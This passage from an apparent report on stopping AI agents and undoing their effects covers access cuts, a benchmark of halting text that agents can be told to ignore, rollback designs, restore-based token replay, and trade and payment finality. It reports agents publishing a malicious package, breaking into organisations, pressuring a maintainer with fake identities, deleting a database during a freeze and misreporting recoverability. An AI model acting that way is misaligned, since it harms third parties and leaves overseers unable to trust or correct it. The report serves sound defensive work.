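| Access to the model | Seconds, once the current reply is complete | Scripts that need no model, agents that can switch to another model | Everyone who uses the same key, or the same model |

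Cutting access to the model is often a good first step because it ends the loop for every agent and sub-agent on the same model account, wherever they run. It would have halted the sub-agent in the timeline within seconds if that sub-agent used the model to choose each change. If the sub-agent was a simple script working through a list, cutting access would have had no effect, and the engineer would have had to deal with the token.

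The effect of a network cut depends on what network access the operator gave the agent. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes four levels of access in the NCSC's advice. An agent may have the whole internet, an approved list of destinations, only the service that runs its model, or no outside access because the model runs inside the same sandbox (a closed environment). At the third level, cutting a single connection halts the agent. At the fourth, there is no outside connection to cut, so the operator has to stop the model or the process inside the sandbox. Amazon's documentation also warns that removing a firewall rule may not interrupt connections that are already open, so a network cut may not take effect immediately.

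Cutting off the agent's access to the model and the network first leaves its process in memory, where investigators can examine it. The operator can then revoke credentials, which also affects anything that has already left the computer, and clear the queues and schedules. This order is unsuitable for an agent that controls machinery, which may be dangerous if it suddenly loses its controller.

Collateral disruption depends mostly on what the agents share. If ten agents use one account, revoking it halts all ten, so an engineer who suspects one of them has a reason to hesitate. The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity, and Heaton notes that this lets someone who sees odd activity at 2 a.m. switch off only the agent responsible. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, the NCSC also advises making it easy for third parties to see whose agent is contacting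 them. If the agents' traffic had carried a label identifying OpenAI, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI on the day it found the intrusion, although agents trying to break in might remove such a label.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, collateral disruption affected every customer of two Anthropic models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Perez describes it as the same model as Claude Mythos 5, with classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic removed some of the safeguards from Mythos 5 and offered it only to selected organisations that defend networks or run infrastructure.

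On 12 June, the US government then ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both models. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could separate requests by subject but not users by nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models remained available.

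Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026) takes the figure from Axios, so it isn't independent confirmation. By the source's account, the deadline was 2:30 p.m., and Anthropic did not meet it. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to the company, and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

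The withdrawal took up to nine hours from the call and a little over four and a half hours from the directive. Neither figure measures how fast Anthropic can switch off a model, because both include the time the company spent arguing, reading the order and deciding what to do.

The disruption lasted far longer. University of Surrey researchers note that users in allied countries lost access without warning. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported on 1 July that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5, 19 days after the order. According to Perez, Anthropic had first trained a classifier to block the method of bypassing its safeguards that prompted the order.

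A provider that checked nationality when users signed up could have complied more narrowly, but it would have had to collect sensitive information about every user in case such an order came. Even withdrawing Fable 5 completely would not have stopped every agent that relied on it, because an agent's harness can send requests to another model.

### Halting someone else's agent

The operator of a website under attack can control the text the agent reads, even though it can't end the agent's process or cut off its model. Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested whether such text can halt an agent in the middle of a task. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, gives web-browsing agents 550 harmful prompts that use ten known ways of getting around a model's safeguards. The tasks include collecting personal data and scanning sites for security flaws. The researchers place a halting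 text on the second page each agent visits, and count a success only if the agent stops as soon as it reaches the text, before doing any harm.

The revised 2026 version of the paper compares four kinds of text: a hand-written command to stop, a legal notice citing computer crime laws, a string of characters that a program optimised to make a model refuse, and AutoGuard. AutoGuard is hidden text that an automated search selected because it led models to conclude that their task was illegitimate. The success rates below are averages across several models and types of agent, and exclude runs in which the agent refused before seeing the text. The last column comes from 250 harmless tasks given to one model, GPT-5.2.

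| Text on the page | Harmful runs halted at once | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Command to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 48.4% |

A signal can halt an agent in mid-task, but not dependably. AutoGuard's highest halt rate was 98 percent, with agents that used Grok-4.3 and could see images. Averaged over all four texts, the halt rate ranged from 46 percent for GPT-5.2 to 9 percent for Gemma 4. AutoGuard's rate fell to 16 percent with agents that had been instructed to ignore halting text. Anyone who deliberately sends out a harmful agent can add such an instruction with one sentence.

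The texts also halted agents that were doing nothing wrong. The command to stop cut the share of harmless tasks that agents completed from 79 percent to under 1 percent, because it applied to any agent that read it. Lee and colleagues suggest placing the text only on pages where harm is concentrated, such as account settings, payments and bulk exports. That would limit the disruption, though legitimate agents need those pages too.

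Real success rates would probably be lower. The benchmark ensures that every agent that reaches the second page reads the text, whereas a real agent may skip the page or process it in a way that drops hidden text. If a third of harmful agents never saw the text, a 47 percent success rate would fall to 31 percent. The researchers ran each combination only once, and they measured whether agents halted but not whether the agents that carried on did harm.

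A site that has identified the agent's account or address can block it without relying on the agent to comply. Hidden text is most useful before then, when the site can't yet tell agents from human visitors, because people never see the text.

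## What a halted software agent leaves behind

An agent can no longer act once its last process has ended and its last token has expired. The work it finished before then stays in place, including changed records, merged code and sent emails. Someone has to repair these effects, and how much they can repair depends mostly on what the agent did before it halted.

### Four classes of action

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes by what it takes to undo them. The classes describe effects on the world, which the paper separates from the agent's own state, meaning its conversation and notes. An operator can always roll back the agent's own state by deleting the later part of the conversation.

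| Class | Meaning | Examples | Cost of undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file, querying a database | None |
| Reversible | Another action restores the earlier state exactly | Creating a file, which the agent can delete again | Usually small |
| Compensable | No exact inverse exists, but a later action can make the result acceptable | Sending an email, booking a ticket that can be cancelled for a fee | Always more than zero |
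| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive | Deleting the only copy of some data | Full repair is impossible |

Zhai and colleagues label the no-effect class "idempotent", which is confusing because programmers call an operation idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a file fits that definition, so an idempotent tool may still be very unsafe to use.

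The classes follow the saga, a database design. Long transactions held database resources and delayed shorter ones. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones. The database then guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions repair the partial run. If a travel program books a flight and a hotel but can't find a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

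Each step of a saga takes effect immediately, so other people can see and use its result before the saga has finished. AI agents have the same problem. If the program held the last hotel room for an hour, the hotel may have turned somebody else away, and the cancellation doesn't help that person.

Whether an action is reversible can also change over time. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) includes a category for actions that are reversible only while some condition holds. Deletions at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's database, now fit this category because customers can cancel them within 48 hours.

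Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's tools that have no effect or a reversible one. An agent with nine harmless tools and one that deletes backups has a ratio of 0.9. They conclude that at least a tenth of its actions will be difficult or impossible to undo, but this is true only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often. It might delete a backup once in 10,000 actions, and that action could do more damage than all the others. A list of the tools that can do irreversible things is therefore more useful to an operator than the ratio.

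### One job, step by step

Suppose a small company tells an agent to release a new version of its software. At 10:30 an engineer notices that the new code contains the password to the customer database, and halts the agent. She then finds that the agent has also put 400 customers on the wrong price plan.

| Time | Action | Class | Repair | What the repair can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Changes the price plan in 400 customer records | Reversible while the old values exist | Write the old values back | Invoices already sent at the wrong price |
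| 10:05 | Merges the new code into the company's main copy | Reversible | Merge a second change that cancels the first | The password, which remains in the project's history |
| 10:10 | Emails the 400 customers about the new version | Compensable | Send a correction | Customers who never read the correction |
| 10:15 | Publishes the new version as a package on a public index | Compensable, except for the leaked password | Withdraw the package, publish a clean version and replace the password | Copies already installed elsewhere, and any data taken with the password |
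| 10:20 | Deletes the latest database backup to free space | Irreversible unless another copy exists | Look for another copy | Anything stored only in that backup |

The agent kept no log of the old price plans, so they existed only in the backup. The change to the records was reversible until 10:20, when a later action destroyed what the engineer needed to undo it. If she had halted the agent at 10:12, she could have restored the records, cancelled the merge and sent a correction the same morning.

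A saga runs its compensating transactions in reverse order. If an agent raises a price from £5 to £6 and then to £7, undoing the newer change first restores the original £5, but undoing the older change first leaves the price at £6. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes software that sorts an agent's logged actions in this way, so that it compensates for an action only after dealing with everything that depended on it.

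In the example, strict reverse order would have the engineer looking for a backup while strangers could log in to the customer database. Many of the repairs don't depend on each other, so she can put the most urgent ones first:

1. Replace the database password. This makes the leaked copy useless, even on machines she can't reach.
2. Withdraw the package, so that nobody else installs it.
3. Cancel the merge, and only then build and publish a clean version. A version built earlier would contain the same faulty code.
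4. Send the correction, which can now tell customers which version to install.
5. Restore another copy of the backup to a separate machine, and copy only the old price plans into the live records. Restoring the whole database would erase every order since the backup.

An available colleague should start looking for the backup immediately, since a hosting company may keep deleted data for only a limited time.

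Zhai and colleagues propose a simpler rule for a related problem, in which a user changes the instructions while the agent is working. The agent finds its earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, undoes everything from there onwards and continues from that point. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, the results were as good as starting again from the beginning, and the agent threw away 14.6 times fewer completed steps.

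The rule is less suitable after a halt. Zhai and colleagues assign each tool's class in advance, so in the example they would still count the change to the records as reversible after the agent had deleted the backup. The rule would start from the email and leave the faulty merge and the wrong price plans in place. It relies on the agent to fix reversible mistakes as it carries on, so when the agent has halted for good, people have to check the reversible actions too.

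### Repairs on other people's machines

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. No AI agent was involved. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, which spared computers that were switched off or offline then, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had already crashed. Many kept crashing before they could download the corrected file, so somebody had to start each one in recovery mode and delete the faulty file by hand. If this took ten minutes for each of the 8.5 million machines, the total would be about 1.4 million hours of work, or roughly 700 people working full-time for a year.

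An agent can also leave this kind of damage by publishing software. In July 2026, after searching its old test records, Anthropic disclosed incidents including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers install software. The package ran on 15 outside systems. Withdrawing a package from an index prevents new installations but doesn't remove it from machines that already have it. Installed software can usually read whatever the person who installed it can read, so the owners of those machines have to check them and replace any passwords and keys stored there.

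The publisher also has to find those owners, and Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations that its models had broken into. An index can count downloads but may not record who made them. A single download by a company may also end up on many of its machines.

Some lasting effects are on people's beliefs and decisions. The UK's AISI reported in August 2026 that an agent had used fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer. Halting the agent would end the messages, but the maintainer would still believe that several people wanted something from them. To correct this, the operator would have to tell the maintainer which identities were fake. A maintainer who has already accepted a change under this kind of pressure also has to review and perhaps remove it, and copies of the project downloaded in the meantime will still contain it.

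During an incident, it is difficult to work out what can be undone. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of a project belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, during a freeze on changes. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked. The PocketOS data also turned out to be recoverable.

A language model generates an agent's account of the damage, possibly without checking with the hosting service, so the operator should ask the service directly. The agent could just as easily report that a failed restore had worked, which is worse than wrongly reporting data as lost because nobody would keep looking for other copies. Until the operator knows what is recoverable, it is sensible not to write new data to the affected storage, as this may overwrite it.

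### How recovery systems work

Recovery software generally relies on three methods. A snapshot is a complete copy of a system's state at one moment, and restoring it also discards legitimate changes made since. An undo log records each change along with the old value, so an operator can reverse only the harmful ones. When neither can restore the earlier state, as with a sent email, the software needs a compensating transaction, which is a new action that offsets the effects of the original.

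Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, combined several of these ideas in a group of AI agents that repair faults in cloud systems. The repairing agent works in batches of at most 20 commands, and only one agent can make changes at a time. The system measures how bad the fault is before and after each batch:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × breaches of service agreements + w₃ × lost capacity

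The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each item counts. If the severity is higher after the batch than before, an undo agent reverses the listed changes, newest first, to restore the earlier state. STRATUS also rejects commands that it can't undo or replaces them with ones that it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

On two collections of simulated cloud faults, STRATUS repaired faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to its ability to undo a failed repair and try another.

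They also prove that the severity never ends up higher than it started. The proof assumes every undo is exact, which they acknowledge is hard to achieve for effects on outside services. It also doesn't cover what happens within a batch. In one of their examples, a faulty repair raises the severity from 15 to 30 before the system undoes it. The other agents see only the 15 before and after, but customers would have been affected while the severity was 30.

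*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of AI agents. The system pairs each step with a compensating step and records which steps depend on which. If a flight booking fails, the system can cancel the related hotel and train bookings and leave unrelated ones alone. Chang and Geng report that it plans and coordinates better during disruptions than language models do by themselves. However, their test scenarios, which include planning a Thanksgiving dinner and coordinating a wedding, mostly show whether the system can replan and provide less evidence that it can repair changes already made to real services.

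Kang and colleagues tested a simplified version of SagaLLM on customer service tasks with six AI models. It improved the average task score in 7 of the 18 combinations of model and task type. Their own system, POLAR, looks for a way to undo each action before the agent takes it, scores how complete the undo would be, and blocks the action if that score is below 0.8. A sequence gets the score of its worst step, so one irreversible step gives the sequence a score of zero. POLAR improved the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations, with the largest gains in weaker models handling airline bookings. It often lowered the task score of the strongest models, probably in part because it blocked actions that customers had legitimately requested.

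These scores measure whether the agent completed its task, not how much harm the system prevented. A company might accept a lower score from an agent that never deletes anything irreplaceable. But the results suggest that banning all irreversible actions would make agents much less useful, because customers want some of those actions.

Agents built to repair systems also do worse in more realistic conditions. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) tests them on a continuous stream of overlapping faults and noisy alerts. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. The agents often found the faulty component, but as the workload rose they seldom repaired it in time.

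### When recovery repeats the action

If an agent asks a service to do something and never receives confirmation, for example because the network fails, the action may or may not have taken effect. Killing an agent in the middle of a request creates the same uncertainty, and an agent that retries the request after a restart may perform the action twice.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on two small language models on 12 business tasks, including renewing a subscription and updating a database. The agents completed 84 percent of the tasks when nothing went wrong. When the service carried out the request but the confirmation was lost, they succeeded in only 47 percent of the cases they had completed normally. Agents that simply retried caused duplicate effects in 53 percent of all runs. Larger commercial models showed a similar gap between completing tasks and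 recovering from faults.

A common safeguard is to attach a unique label to each request so that the service can recognise and ignore repeats. This reduced duplicates only from 53 to 45 percent, because just three of the 12 services checked the labels. On those three, there were no duplicates. Keeping a log on the agent's side reduced duplicates only to 52 percent, since the log could not show whether the service had acted. Before restarting an agent, an operator should therefore query each service to find out which actions it has completed.

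Restoring an agent from a snapshot can make these labels ineffective. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 and then crashes. After its software restores it to a point before the transfer, it sends the money again. A conventional program would normally reuse the original label, but the language model generates a new one, so the bank treats the second request as a new payment. In the researchers' simulation, the duplicate payment occurred in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. None of the 12 agent frameworks they surveyed guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once.

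The harness can avoid part of this problem by creating the label itself and storing it outside the snapshot before sending the request. Zheng and colleagues also propose having another language model compare each request after a restore with a log of earlier actions, to catch repeats that differ in wording. They have not yet tested this, and that model could make mistakes.

A restore can also bring back permissions that the agent has already used. In another of their examples, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a token valid for one deletion. After the deletion, a dishonest employee restores the agent to the moment before it used the token and tells it to delete a different customer's data. The second deletion succeeded in both attempts when the service checked only that the token was genuine, but failed when the service kept a list of used tokens.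 Anyone restoring an agent after an incident should therefore cancel its old approvals and credentials first, or the restored agent may regain the access that the stop took away.

Even a perfect restore of an agent's own state is often not enough to fix a failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. These numbers are uncertain because a language model classified the runs. Most of the runs were question-answering tasks, so restoring an agent's own state would probably help even less for agents with more power over outside systems.

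An example from Wang and colleagues shows what such a restore leaves behind. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, for information. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. A restore would have removed the agent's mistaken belief that it had asked the right person, but the account would have kept the wrong name.

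### Leaked secrets and missing records

If an agent has leaked a password or key, the owner can replace it, though this can take considerable work. After an intrusion like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents read hundreds of the company's stored secrets, it is safest to replace every secret the agents read, whether or not they used it. An agent that only reads data can therefore leave hundreds of secrets to replace. Replacing a key also doesn't undo what an intruder did with it while it still worked. If the agent leaked medical records or private messages, the owner can't replace them, and nobody can confirm that every copy is gone.

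Research on agents that keep information between tasks rarely deals with rollback. *Always-On Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), covers 435 works related to such agents and records which operations each one dealt with. Retrieving stored information came up in 269 works and rollback in only 27, the fewest of the ten operations. The rollback count includes restoring an agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished task and undoing effects on outside services. Ding and colleagues conclude that undoing outside effects is rarer still. Their selection of works is not exhaustive, so the size of the gap matters more than the exact share.

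They argue that one reason is that most agents don't log which information led to which action. If somebody later discovers that an agent relied on a forged document, there may be no list of the decisions the document affected. Repair also requires records. The software described in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* uses the result of each original action to fill in the compensating one. To cancel a hotel booking, for example, it needs the booking number that the hotel returned.

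An agent's harness can save these details with little overhead as the agent works, in a log that the agent can't alter. Without such a log, the people cleaning up after a halt have to reconstruct the agent's actions from the records of every service it used, and some of the companies running those services may have no reason to help.

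## Unwinding executed trades and payments

When a halted agent was trading shares or paying bills, its operator usually can't reverse the transactions by restoring the old records, because somebody else now owns the shares or has the money. That person may have done nothing wrong and may already have relied on the transaction. Markets and banks already have rules about who can cancel a mistaken transaction, on what grounds and by when.

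### From execution to settlement

Suppose an agent orders 1,000 shares. The agent's firm can cancel the order without asking anyone until an exchange matches it with a seller, which may take only a fraction of a second for a widely traded share. The match executes the trade and binds both sides. After that, the firm needs the exchange to cancel the trade. If the exchange doesn't, the firm can only sell the shares again, a compensating action that costs it any fall in the price since the purchase.

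The exchange then passes the trade to a clearing house, which becomes the counterparty to both the buyer and the seller. The clearing house also nets each firm's trades, so a firm that bought 1,000 shares and sold 900 receives only 100. Cancelling a trade means recalculating these net amounts. CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports that the clearing house for US shares delayed its processing on the evening of the flash crash because exchanges had cancelled so many trades.

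Shares and money change hands at settlement. Since May 2024, US share markets have settled trades one business day after they are made, so the agent's purchase settles on Tuesday. In futures markets, firms pay their losses every day. Based on closing prices on 6 May 2010, CME's clearing house collected about $4.07 billion from firms that had lost money and paid it to those that had gained.

### When a price is clearly erroneous

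US exchanges can declare a trade void if its price was "clearly erroneous". The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, can do the same for trades made away from the exchanges. An official compares the trade with a reference price, normally the last sale before it, and voids the trade if the gap reaches a threshold. Nasdaq's *Clearly Erroneous Filing* and FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* list the same thresholds:

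| Reference price or type of event | Regular hours, for securities without price bands | Before the opening and after the close |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

Most shares now have automatic price bands during regular hours, and the SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2022) largely ended reviews of trades made within them. Since October 2022, such a trade generally stands even if a faulty program made it, with a few exceptions, such as when the reference price was wrong after a stock split. Exchanges can still cancel trades that their own faulty systems let through outside the bands, or that took place after trading in the share had officially halted.

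For trades that still qualify, a firm has to file a complaint with Nasdaq within 30 minutes of the trade. If the price was extreme, an official may accept a complaint up to 60 minutes after the trade. Officials generally decide within 30 minutes of receiving the complaint, and at the latest by 9:30 the next trading morning. The firm has to give the time, price and number of shares, and explain why it thinks the trade was a mistake. Nasdaq's online form also includes an addition problem, presumably to keep out automated submissions.

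The half-hour limit for filing a complaint can expire before anyone notices the problem. Knight Capital's system traded for about 45 minutes, so a complaint filed as soon as it stopped would have been too late for the first 15 minutes of trades. Exchange officials can also act without a complaint, generally within 30 minutes of detecting the error. FINRA's officers have about the same amount of time after they learn of a trade.

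Considerable losses can fall below the thresholds. If a stock last sold for $40 and an agent pays $43.90 for 10,000 shares in the evening, the firm has overpaid by $39,000 and the trade stands. At $44 an official could cancel it. Because the test is mainly about price, the exchange also won't undo a trade in which an agent buys the wrong company's shares, or a hundred times too many of the right one, at the market price.

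FINRA has a separate rule for errors lasting several days in which traders relied on the same false information about a security, such as the number of shares issued. Its officers can cancel all of these trades except those that have reached their settlement date. With one-day settlement, an officer who learns on Wednesday of an error that began on Monday can no longer cancel Monday's trades.

### The 60 percent threshold of 6 May 2010

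The exchanges and FINRA used these powers on a large scale after the flash crash. At the time, the ordinary threshold for an event involving five or more securities was 10 percent, but the exchanges could choose a higher one and chose 60 percent. According to the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Changes Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010), investors were unclear about how the exchanges reached this figure, which added to the confusion. BATS, one of the exchanges, explained that agreeing on the percentage delayed the announcement.

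In total, they cancelled 20,761 trades in shares worth about $212 million at their 2:40 p.m. prices. More than a third of the trades were at five cents or less. Most of these were sales to firms that had to keep an offer to buy in the market at all times and had posted one at about a cent, not expecting anyone to accept it.

The exchanges let many more bad trades stand than they cancelled. The SEC (2010) found that about 14,500 of that afternoon's trades were at a loss of more than 60 percent, while about 87,000, six times as many, were at a loss of between 10 and 60 percent. Those 87,000 were past the ordinary threshold for cancellation but short of the one the exchanges chose. An investor who sold 1,000 shares at $16 after a price of $40 had the whole trade cancelled, while one who sold at $16.40 lost $23,600.

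### Why exchanges don't cancel more

Cancelling a trade also affects the other side, who may have made further trades because of it. Suppose a trader bought the 1,000 shares at $16 and sold them a minute later at $30. The sale price is only 25 percent below $40, so the sale stands. If the exchange cancels the purchase, the trader has sold shares it doesn't own and has to buy them at $40 once the price has recovered, turning a $14,000 profit into a $10,000 loss.

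Someone who paid $16 for a $40 share on 6 May was buying when the market was desperately short of buyers, and traders who fear cancellation are less willing to buy in a crash. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that firms whose systems had paused considered the possibility that trades would be cancelled when deciding what to do next. The trading firm GETCO made a similar argument to the SEC. Firms that don't know which of their trades will stand may stop trading until they find out, or make speculative trades to protect themselves, which can move prices further.

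GETCO and three other firms proposed changing the price of a mistaken trade instead of cancelling it. In the example, the exchange could raise the $16 to $28, which is 30 percent below $40. The seller would recover half of the $24 lost on each share, and the trader would still have the shares to deliver and a $2,000 profit. This seems fairer to both sides, but somebody still has to choose the new price. The SEC approved the exchanges' cancellation rules without this change and called them a first step. Another investment firm, Wellington, argued that the exchanges should prevent mistaken trades and cancel them only in extraordinary circumstances. The 2022 change moved the rules in that direction.

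Knight Capital's trading error in August 2012 was a major test of the new thresholds. According to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*, the New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six. One was Wizzard Software, which had risen from $3.50 to $14.76. The error affected more than 20 stocks, so the threshold for cancelling trades was 30 percent. The 10 percent threshold would probably have covered many more trades, since 37 stocks had moved by more than that.

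A firm whose error spreads to more stocks can therefore have less chance of getting its trades cancelled. In 2010 ICI, a trade association for investment funds, warned that somebody might exploit this by deliberately causing one more erroneous trade to push an event over the limit. But a higher threshold for large events makes sense, because cancelling thousands of trades at once leaves many more firms unsure of what they own.

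Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said that clearly defined rules had given the market certainty about which of Knight's trades could be broken, according to the law firm CMS (2012). Financial Planning's *Schapiro* reports that she later said the SEC had no concrete plans to change the rules. The SEC (2013) said Knight had sent millions of erroneous orders, but few of the resulting trades were erroneous enough to cancel.

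### When a payment becomes final

Payments go through similar stages, with banks instead of an exchange. Suppose an agent tells its company's bank to wire $50,000 to a supplier at another bank. In the United States, section 4A-211 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, determines when the company can still change its mind:

- Before its bank accepts the order, normally by sending the payment on, the company can cancel by notifying the bank in time for it to react.
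- After that, its bank has to agree, and must also cancel the order it sent to the next bank. A payment system's own rules may allow cancellation without this agreement.
- Once the supplier's bank has accepted the payment, agreement alone isn't enough. The order must have been unauthorised, or the result of a mistake that duplicated a payment, sent too much or paid somebody who wasn't entitled to the money.

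These grounds cover some typical software mistakes, such as the restored agent's duplicate $500 transfer. An agent that pays a genuine invoice two months early, or buys something its owner didn't want, has made neither a duplicate payment nor an overpayment. Even after a valid cancellation, the supplier's bank has to recover the money from the supplier under the ordinary law of mistake, and the supplier may have spent it.

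European law focuses more on what happens when a bank fails. Under the EU's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998, each payment system it covers sets a moment after which nobody can revoke a transfer order. The order remains binding even if the bank that sent it then goes bankrupt. Some countries had previously dated a bankruptcy back to midnight, which put the whole day's payments in doubt. If bank A pays bank B €100 million in the morning, B uses the money to pay bank C, and A fails that afternoon, reversing A's payment could make B fail too. Finality protects everyone further down the chain, much as exchanges protect traders who have already hedged.

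Instant payments leave the least time. A 2024 EU regulation requires an instant payment in euros to reach the recipient's account within ten seconds, at any hour of any day. Euro-area banks have had to let customers send these payments since October 2025. Customers generally can't revoke a payment order once their bank has received it. If each payment takes the full ten seconds, an agent sending them one after another can complete 180 in the half hour that OpenAI gives its staff to rule out a false alarm, and far more if it sends them in parallel.

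The regulation therefore relies on checks before the payment. The bank has to compare the recipient's name with the account number before the customer authorises the transfer, and customers can set a maximum amount. The name check catches a wrong account number, but it doesn't help if the agent has chosen the wrong supplier and entered that supplier's details correctly.

Card payments are easier to reverse. A US credit card holder has 60 days from the date of the statement to dispute a billing error, and the card networks have procedures for taking money back from the shop. An operator who expects an agent to make mistakes could have it pay by card where possible, although a shop that delivered what the agent ordered usually keeps the money.

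### Citibank and the $900 million

Finality determines whether a transfer stands, but the recipient may still have to give the money back. On 11 August 2020 Citibank, which administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to pass on about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders. It sent them about $894 million, nearly all of it the bank's own money, which repaid the entire loan. Citibank spent two years finding out whether the lenders had to return the mistaken payment.

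To make the interest payment, staff had to enter it in the loan software as a full repayment and divert the principal to an internal account. This required changing three settings, but they changed only one, so the principal went to the lenders. Three people approved the payment. Staff noticed the error the next morning and asked for the money back the same day. Some lenders returned their share, but ten investment managers kept about $500 million.

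The lenders argued that Revlon did owe them the money. New York law lets creditors keep a mistaken payment of a debt if they didn't know about the mistake and had done nothing to cause it. In February 2021 a federal judge in New York ruled for the lenders. The payments matched Revlon's debt to the cent, and he found that the lenders had reasonably believed the payments were intentional, since a bank as sophisticated as Citibank was unlikely to make such an error.

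An appeals court overturned the decision in September 2022. The loan wasn't due until 2023, so the lenders had no right to the money yet. The court also held that a careful lender would have asked questions, because Revlon was in financial trouble and nobody had announced an early repayment.

Citibank detected its mistake in less than a day, but the ruling came 25 months after the payment. If the loan had been due on the day of the transfer, the lenders would have had a much stronger case for keeping the money. Citibank might then have had to claim it from Revlon, which filed for bankruptcy in June 2022. An agent that mistakenly pays off a genuine debt could put its operator in this position, and stopping the agent faster wouldn't help.

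### Rewriting a blockchain

A blockchain has no bank or exchange official who can cancel a payment. Each computer in the network keeps a copy of the ledger and accepts only changes that follow the shared rules. The best-known exception occurred in 2016 on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, and involved The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the network. On 17 June an attacker exploited a flaw in the program to take about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth more than $50 million.

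The program happened to have a waiting period that kept the attacker from withdrawing the money for several weeks. Ethereum's developers used the time to write a new version of the network's software that would move the ether to a new program, from which investors could reclaim it. Most of the network adopted this change, known as a fork, on 20 July, 33 days after the theft. A minority objected that nobody should be able to rewrite the ledger and carried on with the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

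The rescue required a delay, a loss large enough to concern the whole network and an agreement among thousands of people. When a software accident locked more than 500,000 ether in 2017, the network did not adopt a similar rescue. An operator whose agent sends cryptocurrency to the wrong address should assume that only the recipient can return it.

### When the payer is an AI agent

Companies are now letting AI agents make payments. PYMNTS (2025) describes a protocol by OpenAI and the payments company Stripe that lets agents find products and start payments through existing payment systems. An agent's mistaken payments are therefore as final as anyone else's. It is less clear who bears the loss when an agent does something its owner didn't ask for.

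US rules on consumer transfers treat a payment as authorised if the customer gave their password to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person was no longer authorised. Nobody has settled whether an AI agent counts as such a person, and some banks are trying to answer the question in their contracts. Under JPMorgan Chase's terms from January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does, according to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). Wells Fargo adopted a similar rule from 24 November 2026 and disclaims any duty to monitor agents. If courts uphold these terms, customers will find it much harder to recover a payment by claiming it was unauthorised.

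Several banks also bar outside agents from making payments. JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup let customers share their account data with approved services, but don't allow agents to log in and move money. Charles Schwab's chief executive said his firm blocks 10 to 20 attempts by agents to move clients' money each week. An agent that logs in with the customer's password looks like the customer to the bank, so the bank has to notice a difference before it can block the agent.

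The banks also have commercial reasons to restrict agents. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) cites an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that paying 3 percent on deposits that now earn no interest would cost three large banks $47 billion a year. Agents that automatically move idle savings to better accounts could force the banks to pay that interest. There is little evidence of harm so far. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* reports that some agents tried to go beyond their instructions, but it found no confirmed case of a customer losing money.

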